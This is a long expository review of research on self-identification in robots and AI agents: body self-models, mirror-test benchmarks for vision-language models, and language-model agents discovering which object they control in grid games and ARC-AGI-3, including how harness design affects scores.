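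The robot's designers programmed it to model its body first so that it would need few physical tests. Each run used about 250,000 simulations but only 16 physical movements. Robots can also learn to walk by trial and error without a model of themselves, but that takes hundreds or thousands of physical tests, some of which may cause damage. As in the trap game, it makes sense to test first when mistakes have serious consequences.

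*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) makes the same distinction among robots that recover from damage. Some build a model of their own dynamics, while others search for a working behaviour without first modelling their configuration. Searching often relies on the damaged robot still resembling a simulation made before the damage, whereas self-modelling can handle very large changes.

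### More detailed models of the body

Recent robots learn much more precise models. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, combine camera images, joint readings and a few measured positions of the arm's end to calculate the axis each joint turns around. On a real six-axis arm, the model predicted the position of the arm's end with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model. Chen and Tan also used self-models to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. They warn that a model can fit the images well and still represent the joints incorrectly.

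In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blur and noise in camera images made robots worse at predicting their own shape, planning movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from a cluttered background restored most of the lost performance.

The best evidence that an explicit body model can help an agent reach a goal comes from KnowBody, which Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present in *Know Your Body*. KnowBody connects a robot arm to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text. The vision-language model may know what letter to write, but its commands specify where the gripper should go, whereas the writing happens at the tip of the pen. KnowBody calculates the gripper's target as

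p* = x* − R* × r

Here x* is the desired position of the pen tip, r is the offset from gripper to tip, and R* is the gripper's orientation. If the pen points straight down and its tip is 12 centimetres below the gripper, the gripper has to stop 12 centimetres above the paper. When the robot grips the pen again, KnowBody discards the old offset but keeps its measurements of the fingers.

Lou and colleagues ran 32 trials in which the robot had to place a toy duck, push an apple, write or pour. It completed 75% of trials with KnowBody and 25% when the same vision-language model used ordinary control software. In a separate test, KnowBody could update its body model and its record of what had worked. It needed 29% to 53% fewer rounds of planning for its fifth success at each task than for its first.

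These results show that an explicit model is useful, but they don't support the claim that acting requires one, because the robot sometimes succeeded without it. The model also contains no marker for which robot is "me", and it doesn't need one because only one arm is connected to the software.

### Finding one body among several

A humanoid robot standing next to an identical one has to tell which body is its own to learn its shape from a camera across the room. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to a robot with 29 joints in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. The robot had its joint angles and the outlines of two bodies in each image, but it was not told which outline was its own or what it looked like.

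The researchers trained one network to turn the joint angles into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each outline. For each image, a program combined the two outlines, giving more weight to the one whose list was more similar to the list for the joint angles. Training rewarded the networks when the joint angles matched the combination from the same moment better than combinations from other moments. Only the robot's own outline changes with its joint angles, so the networks had to favour it to improve.

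The trained system picked the right outline 99.7% of the time when the other body was a person. It could have done so partly by learning what a robot looks like, but it was also right 99.5% of the time in simulated scenes with two identical robots. Two vision-language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 62% and 59% in those scenes, where guessing would give 50%. Both were given the joint angles but, unlike the networks, had not been trained to match them to outlines.

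This system compares poses, so it can identify its body from one image without making a test movement. But if both robots stood in the same pose, it would have to wait for one to move.

Chen and colleagues then used the chosen outlines to train a model that predicts which points in space the robot's body will fill for any set of joint angles. They swapped some outlines to test how much the predictions depended on choosing the right one. The table shows how well the predicted bodies matched the real one, using an overlap score that would be 1 for a perfect match.

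| Correct outlines used in training | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.107 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 100% | 0.902 |

When a few of the outlines were wrong, the model added faint "ghost" parts where the other body stood. When half were wrong, it couldn't separate the two bodies. The outlines the robot chose itself gave a score of 0.902, the same as perfect labels did.

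Using its body model, the robot touched a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When it had to reach the lamp through a round hole in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts.

This is strong evidence that a body model learned from a shared scene depends on identifying the right body. It supports the dependence claim less directly, because the researchers didn't test how well a robot with a faulty model could reach the lamp. They suggest that finding one's body before modelling it may be a general principle, since infants also distinguish themselves from others before they have a detailed sense of their own bodies. But this is limited support for the order claim, because they built their system to work in that order and didn't compare it with one that learned both together. The order also applies only during training, since a robot that already has its body model can plan a reach from its joint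 angles without looking for itself in an image.

An AI system might control several objects at once, such as a group of drones. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025) treats every object that responds to the system's signals as part of its body. The researchers' program sends signals in random order, sometimes sending none, and compares how much each object changes with and without each signal. It then shuffles the record of when it sent the signal to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference.

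Suppose the program sends a "rise" signal in five of ten steps, and a drone rises by one metre in exactly those five. The five signals could have been arranged among the ten steps in 252 ways, and only the actual arrangement and its exact opposite would produce such a large difference between the steps with the signal and those without it. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is therefore 2/252, or 0.8%. With hundreds of objects, some would pass even this test by luck, so the strictest version of the program requires stronger evidence when it tests more objects.

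In simulations with wind, faulty sensors, failed actions and other agents, the strictest version identified lights and drones almost perfectly. It did much worse with a humanoid's poses and with mixtures of dogs, drones and lights. Its accuracy improved with more random signals, up to about 310 in the mixed task. An agent with an urgent goal might not have time for that much testing.

In the mirror simulations, the program's task was to label both its real body parts and their reflections as its body. Nico also classed its arm and the reflection together. An arm and its reflection both respond to the agent's commands, but to pick up a cup, the agent would have to identify which one could touch it.

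### Noticing a loss of control

A robot that has identified its body may still lose control of it, for instance in strong wind. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* tests a program that keeps checking its control of a simulated spaceship while steering it. The ship falls at a fixed speed, and the program moves it left or right to avoid obstacles. Hidden forces sometimes push the ship sideways.

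The program has a fast measure of control, s, which it updates after each movement:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + K × (p − sₜ₋₁)

Here p is high if the ship moved as intended, and K determines how much the latest movement counts. If s is 0.8, p is 0.2 and K is 0.5, the new value is 0.5. A slower measure follows the fast one in steps of 0.1 every 50 milliseconds. If the slow measure starts at 0.8 and the fast one stays at 0.5, the slow one drops to 0.6 after 100 milliseconds. If the threshold is 0.7, the program would then choose a new strategy, such as steering to the other side of an obstacle.

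In 60 simulations, these measures were usually higher after a change of strategy than before it. But changing strategy more often didn't reduce crashes, so a higher measured sense of control didn't guarantee better steering. The program crashed least often when it gave equal weight to its strategy and its latest observations.

The program always controls the same ship, so it never has to identify which one it controls. But in the game where control switches, a player could use a similar measure to decide when to start looking for another square.

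### What a mirror test can show

In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees ten days to get used to a mirror, then anesthetized them and put red dye on one eyebrow and one ear of each. When the chimpanzees later saw their reflections, they reached for the marks on their own heads. Human children start to pass similar tests at about two, and researchers have also reported that orangutans, elephants, dolphins and magpies have passed.

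Gallup and others took success as a sign of social understanding, because an animal that recognises its reflection may have some idea of how it looks to others. Other researchers think the animal only has to match the movements it feels with those it sees. Nico classified its reflection without any social understanding, so matching can be enough for that task. Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that Nico didn't take the whole test, which also requires an animal to notice a change in its appearance and find the mark on its real body. They doubt that this requirement adds much, because trained pigeons can use a mirror to find blue dots on their bodies.

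Nico also learned in four minutes what takes children nearly two years. Children may be learning something more complicated, so Nico's success doesn't show how they or chimpanzees do it.

### Five rooms for a simulated robot

Ziliotto and colleagues adapted the mirror test for vision-language models. In most conditions of their benchmark, the model has to steer a simulated robot to whichever of three cubes matches the robot's hidden body colour. At each step, the model receives one image and a short text history, then moves the robot forwards or backwards, turns it 30 degrees, or ends the episode. It also gives its current answer about the robot's colour at each step. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

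Ziliotto and colleagues tested eight models, with 21 episodes for each model in each of five conditions:

- **Mirror:** The room has a mirror and no other robots.
- **No mirror:** The room is otherwise the same, so nothing is supposed to reveal the robot's colour.
- **False colour:** The mirror is back, but the instructions tell the model that its robot is a colour that it isn't.
- **Other robots:** One to six other robots move around the room, and some may be the same colour as the model's own.
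- **Clutter:** Other robots and objects partly block the mirror. There is no cube to choose, and Ziliotto and colleagues score the last colour that the model gives for itself.

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each model succeeded. A random choice of cube would be right 33% of the time, but this comparison doesn't apply to the cluttered room.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour | Other robots | Clutter |
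|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 52.4 | 14.3 | 66.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71.4 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 66.7 | 14.3 |
| Gemma4 26B | 57.1 | 9.5 | 28.6 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemma4 31B | 57.1 | 4.8 | 33.3 | 38.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52.4 | 19.0 | 52.4 | 38.1 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 71.4 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 38.1 | 19.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.5 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 0.0 |

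Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are more useful for understanding how models fail than for judging what current ones can do.

Models often saw the mirror but still failed the task. Gemma4 26B saw it in every episode of the basic condition but chose the right cube in only 57.1%. Ministral saw it in 86% and gave the right colour at least once in 67%, but succeeded in only 9.5%, mainly because it rarely finished an episode by choosing a cube. It did so in three of its 21 episodes and chose correctly in two of them.

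Removing the mirror made every model less successful, which supports the claim that choosing the right cube depended on information about the robot's own body. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded in 52.4% of episodes without a mirror. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute this to guessing or to shortcuts, such as regularities in the scenes. Guessing is a reasonable explanation, because if eight models all guessed in every episode, there would be a 37% chance of at least one doing this well. Low scores without a mirror aren't necessarily bad, since a model without evidence could sensibly refuse to choose.

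Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell to 14.3% when the instructions gave a false colour, although it saw the mirror every time. It behaved as if it were almost certain from the start that the stated colour was right and ignored evidence to the contrary. GPT 5.1 did as well as it had in the basic condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right colour at least once in 95% of episodes but chose the right cube in only 33.3%, so it often failed to act on a right answer it had stated.

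### Which reflection moves with me?

The room with other robots most resembles the four-square game, because the model is supposed to look for the reflection that moves with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 71.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus at 66.7%. Gemma4 26B saw the mirror in 95% of episodes but succeeded in 19%.

These scores don't show that the successful models used their own movements. A robot looking straight into a mirror sees its own reflection looking straight back, which is a good clue even if the robot stands still. A model could also choose the wrong reflection and still get the colour right if the two robots matched. Comparing movements is difficult in this benchmark because the model sees only one image at a time and has to rely on text to remember where each reflection was.

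It's also odd that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better here than in the easier room without other robots, where it scored 42.9%. With only 21 episodes in each condition, this could be chance. A stronger test would use robots that look the same apart from a hidden mark, and compare models that can move in front of the mirror with models that must stand still.

The instructions are a simpler explanation for the low scores in the cluttered room than the blocked mirror. The models were instructed to explore and observe the other robots, but not to find their own colour. Most failures came from models that finished without naming a colour, which is a reasonable response to those instructions.

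### Naming a colour too early

Models often named a colour for their robot before the mirror came into view, which Ziliotto and colleagues call confabulation. In the basic condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 62% of episodes, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 57% and Gemma4 31B in 14%. Without a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour in every episode. In the cluttered room, where the models were not asked to identify themselves, they almost never named a colour early, so the request probably encouraged them to guess.

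Some of these early answers may not have been guesses, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour early in 13 episodes of the basic condition, and its first answer was right in at least nine, while random guesses among the three cube colours would be right in about four. In a room with no other robots, any robot the model glimpses must be its own reflection, so it may have seen itself before the benchmark counted the mirror as visible. When other robots were present, nine of its ten early answers were wrong, perhaps because it named the colour of a robot in front of it. It later gave the right colour in all nine of those episodes.

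False instructions were harder to overcome. GPT 5.1 gave a wrong colour early in 12 episodes and later gave the right one in half of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only one of eight such episodes.

These answers show that a model's first statement about itself is a poor sign of when identification has finished, because the model may change its answer later. Since an early guess isn't identification, the answers don't establish that models identified themselves before looking for a cube.

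Models usually saw the mirror before making their final choice. In the basic condition, this was true of all successful episodes for GPT 5.1 and 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 58% for Gemma4 31B. This is weak support for the order claim because the instructions told models to identify their colour using the mirror and then select the matching cube. A model that followed them would produce this order whether or not it would do so unprompted. Choosing a cube also ended the episode, so a model could not look in the mirror afterwards. It could have started walking towards a likely cube while still unsure of its own colour, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

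## Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

Programs like Rainbow learn what they control by adjusting their weights over millions of steps. A large language model can play an unfamiliar game without changing its weights. On each turn it reads a description of the screen, reasons in words and chooses an action, and whatever it learns is stored only in the conversation. If nothing tells it which character it controls, it has to find out from a few moves, as a person would.

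### Games with only colours

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people on games of this kind. The human results came from an earlier experiment in which 32 adults each learned six games while in a brain scanner. Each game had nine levels, and people spent 60 seconds on each, starting again whenever they won or lost.

The games took place on a grid, and every object was a coloured square with an abstract symbol. In Zelda, for example, the player had to collect a key and take it to a door while avoiding monsters, but nothing on the screen showed which square was the player, the key or the door. Each colour kept its meaning throughout a game, so someone who found their character in the first level knew which colour to look for in the other eight.

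In some of these games, unlike the four-square game, other objects react to the player. In Chase, the player has to catch birds that flee from her. If a bird is to her right and she presses "right", both squares may move right, and the key will seem to control the bird too. If she presses "left", her own square moves left while the bird still flees to the right. By moving away from the bird, she can discover that it responds to her position rather than to the key she presses.

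Botos and colleagues gave the games to eight models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. The models received text instead of pictures. The text listed each object's colour and position, the score and anything the character was carrying. In the main condition, a model could reread all its earlier observations, actions and reasoning. Its instructions also described in general terms how grid games work and gave hints about discovering rules.

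The main measure was discovery time, the number of steps an agent took to win a level for the first time, including steps in failed attempts. Botos and colleagues compared each agent's discovery times with people's by calculating the distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. In effect, the calculation pairs the agent's quickest win with the quickest human win, the second quickest with the second quickest, and so on, then averages the gaps. It uses logarithms of the step counts, so taking 20 steps instead of 10 counts as much as taking 2,000 instead of 1,000.

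DeepSeek V4-Pro had the smallest distance, 0.28, compared with 3.07 for a deep Q-learning agent, which learns by reinforcement. If the distances use natural logarithms, as the step counts in the paper suggest, V4-Pro's times typically differed from people's by a factor of about 1.3, and the deep Q-learning agent's by a factor of about 22. The deep Q-learning agent had to adjust its weights for each game, while V4-Pro had already learned from text.

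The distance covers only the levels that an agent won, which makes V4-Pro look a little more like a person than it was. People won 75% of their levels. V4-Pro won at most 55%, because it was not among the three most successful models and the third won 55%. The comparison of success rates is also uneven, since people moved to the next level after 60 seconds regardless of the result, while a model had to win a level twice in a row before moving on.

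Discovery time is a poor measure of how quickly a model found its character. People typically needed 62 steps to win a level of Zelda for the first time, and finding the character might take only one or two. An agent that found its character immediately but misunderstood the key could have the same discovery time as one that found its character slowly and then played well.

The same problem affects the comparison with EMPA, a program that uses approximate Bayesian inference to work out a game's rules and then plans by simulating them. EMPA's distance was 0.49, worse than that of every language model except DeepSeek V4-Flash. It starts with the correct list of the kinds of objects and interactions the games can contain, but Botos and colleagues don't say whether it also knows at the start which object is its character. EMPA could therefore have got this result by skipping identification altogether,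 or by solving it quickly and losing time elsewhere.

### Pressing "up" to find out

One published trace shows a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, identifying its character in Zelda. Its minimal instructions listed the possible actions and the answer format but didn't explain how the game worked. The text described three objects, coloured dark blue, green and orange, and didn't mention a player.

Before its first move, the model wrote about 12,000 characters of reasoning, most of it about which object, if any, it controlled. It wrote, "Without our position, we cannot plan." It considered that it might control the green object or the dark blue one and worked out where each could move. Then it chose "up". The dark blue object moved from (6, 9) to (6, 8), and the model concluded that this was its character.

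One press was enough here to identify the object the model controlled because the green and orange objects stayed still. If they had been wandering monsters, one of them might have moved up by coincidence. The press also moved the dark blue object one step closer to both of the others, so it didn't waste a move if the model was going to visit them anyway. Likewise, in the trap game with the higher goal, the safe test is also the first step of the route.

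Knowing which object it controlled, the model then calculated that the green object was 8 steps away and the orange one 15. But it didn't know that the level required it to take the orange object to the green one, so it mistakenly decided to go to the green one first. It worked out the requirement only after winning, at step 33, and began its second attempt by planning to collect the orange object first.

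In this trace, the model identified its character before planning, as the order claim holds, and gave the dependence claim as its reason. But this is one trace from one run, which Botos and colleagues published to illustrate different kinds of reasoning. They don't report how often models tested for their character, guessed it or never considered it, though they are releasing more than 100,000 traces that could be used to count this. The trace also comes from a different model and different instructions from those behind the distance of 0.28, so it can't explain that result.

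The sentence identifying the dark blue object explicitly marks the controlled entity, and the model relied on it later when it wrote "We are at (12,4)" and counted its steps from there. Botos and colleagues also tested whether models needed written reasoning by running a version in which they couldn't reason in words and saw only their past observations and actions. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 65% to 18%. This version removed both the thinking and the record of it, so the fall doesn't show which mattered more, and identification may have had little to do with it. The eight models still won between 13% and 31% of levels without writing down which object they controlled, so a written marker isn't always necessary, though the network's internal activity could contain another kind of marker.

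Botos and colleagues found that the models' internal activity predicted activity in the players' brains about ten times as well as the other programs' did. However, they compared whole descriptions of the current game and didn't look for the part that distinguished the player's own character from everything else.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to explore, infer the goal, learn how its actions change the game and plan a solution. Human testers showed that people can solve every game.

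Agents receive less help in ARC-AGI-3 than in *Reason to Play*, because nothing divides the screen into objects. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and the actions it may take. The agent has to decide which cells form an object before it can test whether it controls that object.

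Some changes on the screen also follow an action regardless of which action it was. Suppose a bar at the edge of the grid loses one cell after every press. An agent that looks only for things that change when it acts might think it controls the bar. Under the definition Bellemare and colleagues used for Atari games, the agent doesn't control the bar, because "up" and "left" change it in the same way.

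Asking which entity the player controls makes sense in only some of the games. In LS20, for example, the player steers the same figure throughout and can identify it by pressing a button and seeing what moves. Some tiles on the board change a second figure, called the key, when the player's figure steps on them. The player can therefore affect the key only through the first figure, much as the agent in the work on controllable features affects a light switch through its arm.

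In VC33, the player clicks on places in the grid. Any object might respond, but none is her character, so she has to learn what each click does. A third game, AR25, includes a situation that *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) labels "Control changes object". If the same key can move different objects at different times, an agent that has found the first one still has to keep working out what its next action will move, as in the version of the four-square game where control can switch after any press.

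Aioanei and colleagues tested a compressed version of the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at that point in AR25. The model chose the same next step as a successful player in 14 of 16 replies, and in all 16 when they added a note stating the fact missed in an earlier attempt. The difference could easily be due to chance. The model seems to have handled the change of object most of the time.

### From under 1% to 100%

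When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best verified score was 0.51%. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, so an agent scores lower if it takes more actions to complete a level. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the baseline.

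In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI also argued that its own models scored low partly because of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its observations and memory.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize uses for official scores and 13.3% on the public ones. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 grids.

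OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning between moves and summarising old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

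In September, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The autumn scores show the same gap. The figures below for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon with the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December.

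| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page confirms the scores of 100% and 97.5%. It also lists 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal reports that this model leads with the standard harness, at 81.2%. The page gives one score per model and omits the standard-harness scores for these three. The 7.78% it lists for GPT-5.6 comes from the standard harness, but the 99.95% for GPT-6 must come from the other harness, so the increase reflects a better harness as well as a better model. With the standard harness alone, the best score still rose from 0.51% in March to 62.7% in September.

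A model that loses its earlier reasoning could forget which figure it controls. In a game like LS20, it can easily find out again, because the next press will show which figure moves. If it forgot what a particular tile does or which theories it had already ruled out, relearning this might take a dozen moves. Most of the gap between the two harnesses probably comes from this second kind of knowledge.

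An agent can also keep its own records. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that tries a few actions at a time to test its ideas about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files that it can read once the earlier conversation is gone. It scored 75.56 on the public competition leaderboard, while the entry by Aioanei and colleagues, based on the same model, scored 34.38. The difference can't be attributed to the files alone, because Frieder made many other changes and credits the result to their combination. Such files could still let an agent remember what it controls without changing its weights during the game.

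### What a perfect score requires

In a game with one movable figure, an agent that scores near 100% must have found that figure quickly. Six people who completed LS20 took between 13 and 39 actions on its first level. An agent that spent 20 actions looking for its figure would have trouble matching the faster players, even if it then took a good route. GPT-6 Astra and its successors therefore seem able to identify what they control in games like this, unlike the older programs that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

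The score still doesn't measure how well an agent identifies its figure. An agent that finds its figure in one press and then takes 16 steps to the goal gets the same score as one that needs four presses and then takes 13 steps, although the second was worse at finding its figure and better at planning. An agent may also guess correctly from a figure's position or appearance and never test the guess. And in VC33, where an agent has no character to find, a perfect score shows that it learned what its clicks do.

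ARC Prize describes the benchmark as testing four abilities: exploration, modelling, setting goals, and planning and carrying out plans. Finding the controlled figure takes some exploration and some modelling, but it isn't one of the four, and the benchmark doesn't score it separately.

How agents track the game is slightly more informative about the representation claim. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to follow the state of play. Zeng and colleagues describe agents that write each game's mechanism as a program, check it against what has happened and use it to plan. These agents first turn the grid into objects and variables, then look for rules about how actions change them. In a game like LS20, such a program would need a variable for the position of the figure that the keys move.

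Such a variable would explicitly mark the controlled entity, which would be useful because the agent could simulate moves before making them. Zeng and colleagues' method scored about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, though they reran games that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. This result doesn't show that a marker is necessary.

### Knowing the objects and planning badly

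In LS20, an agent can also go wrong in many ways after it has found its figure. The player has to reach a goal and can enter it only if the key matches the goal's picture in shape, colour and orientation. With six shapes, four colours and four orientations, there are 96 possible keys. Stepping on certain tiles rotates the key or changes its shape or colour.

Aioanei and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from seven people and from four attempts by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in the game's own code to see exactly when each player touched a tile. Six of the people completed all seven levels. The model's attempts ended on levels 4, 5, 5 and 6. It must have identified which figure it controlled, since it completed at least three levels each time.

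At the start of level 3, a tile appears that changes the key's colour. All seven people stepped on this tile before the one that rotates the key. The model mentioned the new tile in all four attempts, once calling it a "color wheel", and had a good idea of what the tile did. But in three attempts its plan didn't use this information, and it walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life.

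In each attempt, the model also sent several moves at once, and its figure ended up somewhere unexpected because it had hit a strip that throws it to the next wall. The model's replies included the possibilities that its own program for finding positions was faulty, that the figure had teleported, or that the walls had moved. It spent five to nine replies on the problem without changing its plan. An unexpected movement can mean that an agent has identified the wrong figure, has briefly lost control, or has encountered a new rule, as it had here.

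The model also made simpler mistakes. The first level requires the player to turn the key once, but the model turned it five times in one attempt and nine in another because it treated matching the key to the goal as enough to complete the level. On level 5, which requires two turns, it made 19.

A player can reach a goal without testing the theory behind its plan. In one recording, the model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key so that it matched the goal. The model noticed a flash but thought it had collected the plus, and set off for the goal. The goal would open whether the plus had to be collected or the key had to match, so reaching it couldn't show which theory was right. The model corrected its mistake later, when it saw that the plus was still there.

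In 9 of 18 human recordings, by contrast, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. In one case, this undid a match the player had already made. The extra turn wastes moves in the short term, but it shows the player again what the plus does, which later levels depend on. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that a drive to understand might explain the extra turn, but acknowledge that the recordings don't show the players' motives. Some players may have stepped on the tile by accident.

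Walking to the goal in LS20 was progress, but it didn't test anything the way pressing "right" in the open row did. Whether the player should go back to the plus depends on how much what she learns there will help her on later levels.

When the model had misread something, a note stating the missed fact made its next step more likely to match a successful player's, but advice to check its work did not. After extra training, the model checked its rules far more often but completed fewer new levels in the same time. An agent that repeatedly confirms which figure it controls could have the same trouble, because checks use time and moves it needs for the goal.

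Aioanei and colleagues also showed how unreliable a single attempt can be. They restored four failed attempts to a point before the failure and let the model continue ten times from each, without help. The model completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. A model that finds its character in one attempt may well fail to find it in another from the same position, and vice versa.

### Processes, sessions and accounts

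An agent that works on a computer instead of playing a game may control a process (a running program) or a session (one continuing connection or conversation), and it may act through an account. Neither *Reason to Play* nor ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out which process, session or account is its own. Mirror tests of vision-language models don't test this either, because the model has to work out the hidden colour of a simulated body.

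Agents often don't need to identify which entity they control because the surrounding software does it for them. Frieder's system runs several agent sessions at once and preserves each session's state while the agent uses its tools. In the competition entry by Aioanei and colleagues, ten games share one copy of the model at a time. The software has to send each board to the right conversation, so the model never has to identify which game it is playing. This resembles the textbook set-up in reinforcement learning, where the designer decides what "up" moves before learning starts.

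The problem returns when an agent loses a label or never had one. Suppose an agent starts a long calculation, and the operating system gives the process a number. Hours later, the agent's software summarises the conversation and omits the number. When the agent needs to stop the calculation, it finds four processes with the same name, three of which belong to other people.

The agent could stop one process and see whether its own results stop arriving. That would identify its process, but it has a three-in-four chance of destroying somebody else's work first. The problem is the same as in the trap game, and a safe test is available. The agent can compare the processes' starting times with its own record, or change a setting in its calculation and see which process responds. If the four processes were only reading the same public web page, it wouldn't matter which was which, and the agent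 could leave them alone.

With accounts, unlike white squares, an agent can often look up which one it is using. This is more like the robot JP-B4 getting a reading from its own joint than like watching what moves. But the account name can mislead an agent that has two browser windows signed in to different accounts, if it reads the name in one window and then sends a message from the other. The agent could test the connection directly by saving a draft in the second window and checking which account it appears in.

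Some agents may control several accounts and processes at once, so they have no single controlled entity to identify. As in the games where control moves from one object to another, it is more useful to identify what the next command will affect. An agent about to delete a file needs to determine which account's files the command will reach, whether or not it identifies that account as itself.

If a person and two copies of the same model share an account, its activity log lists everything they do under one name. A copy can't recognise its own edits by their style, because the other copy writes the same way, just as a player can't find her square by its colour when the other squares are the same colour. The copy has to compare the log with a record of what it did and when. If the software has mixed up the two copies' records, that comparison will give the wrong answer.

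## How self-identification can be measured

A high game score doesn't show that an agent is good at self-identification. Any score based on wins or moves, including the ARC-AGI-3 score, also depends on how well the agent learns what the keys do, works out the goal and plans a route.

An agent can also become more successful without gaining any control. *Association of abnormal explicit sense of agency with cerebellar impairment in myoclonus-dystonia* describes a game in which people slide a cursor along the bottom of a screen to catch falling Xs and avoid falling Os. In the "magic" condition, the cursor's catching area grows by 10 pixels near a target, which makes the Xs easier to catch without giving people more control over the cursor. In *Explicit Agency in Patients with Cervical Dystonia*, people play the same kind of game and rate their control and their performance separately after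 each 15-second session. Someone whose control rating rises in the magic condition is probably judging her control partly by her success.

### Telling the agent which entity it controls

Researchers can isolate self-identification by first teaching an agent what the keys do and which tile wins. They can then compare rounds in which a border marks the controlled square with rounds that have the same layout but no border. The keys and the goal are also the same in both, so any difference in the agent's performance should come from having to work out which square it controls.

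In an invented example, an agent averages 12.0 steps with the border and 14.5 without it, so not knowing which square it controls adds 2.5 steps. An ideal observer takes 12.9 steps without the border. If it would also take 12.0 with the border, 0.9 of the agent's extra steps are unavoidable, because even perfect inference needs some evidence. The agent could have avoided the other 1.6, which may come from choosing uninformative presses, drawing the wrong conclusion from them, or continuing to test after the answer was clear.

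This calculation assumes that the agent plays perfectly once it knows its square. Suppose instead that the ideal observer would take only 11.4 steps with the border. The unavoidable delay is then 12.9 − 11.4 = 1.5 steps, and the agent's shortfall in identification is only 1.0 step. The agent is also 0.6 steps slower than the ideal observer when both have the border, which is a planning problem.

Lost rounds have no final step count, but leaving them out would inflate the score of an agent that gives up whenever it can't find its square. Researchers could count every lost round as, say, 40 steps, and also report the number of wins.

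A gap between marked and unmarked rounds supports the claim that a good plan depends on which square the player controls, but the lack of a gap doesn't refute it. In the trap game with the higher goal, a player needs four presses with or without the border, because the first step of her route shows her which square is hers. Researchers can therefore add a third condition that hides the squares' movements until the round ends. She would then need seven presses on average in the trap game, so a good plan depends on which square she controls. In the column game, she needs five presses in all three conditions, so a good plan doesn't depend on which square is hers.

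An agent might also do equally well with and without the border because it never noticed the border. A few trials with the border around the wrong square would reveal this, much as Ziliotto and colleagues used a false colour. If the agent starts by steering as though the marked square were its own, it is using the border. These trials should be rare, since an agent that often met false borders would be right to stop trusting them.

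### When play starts to depend on the answer

One way to test whether players identify their square before pursuing the goal is to record the first press that would bring only one of the candidate squares closer to it. In the open row, pressing "right" would move the left square closer to the goal and the right square further away. But a player who doesn't yet know which square she controls has good reason to start with "right" anyway. If she controls the left square and presses "right" three times, it looks as if she knew from the beginning.

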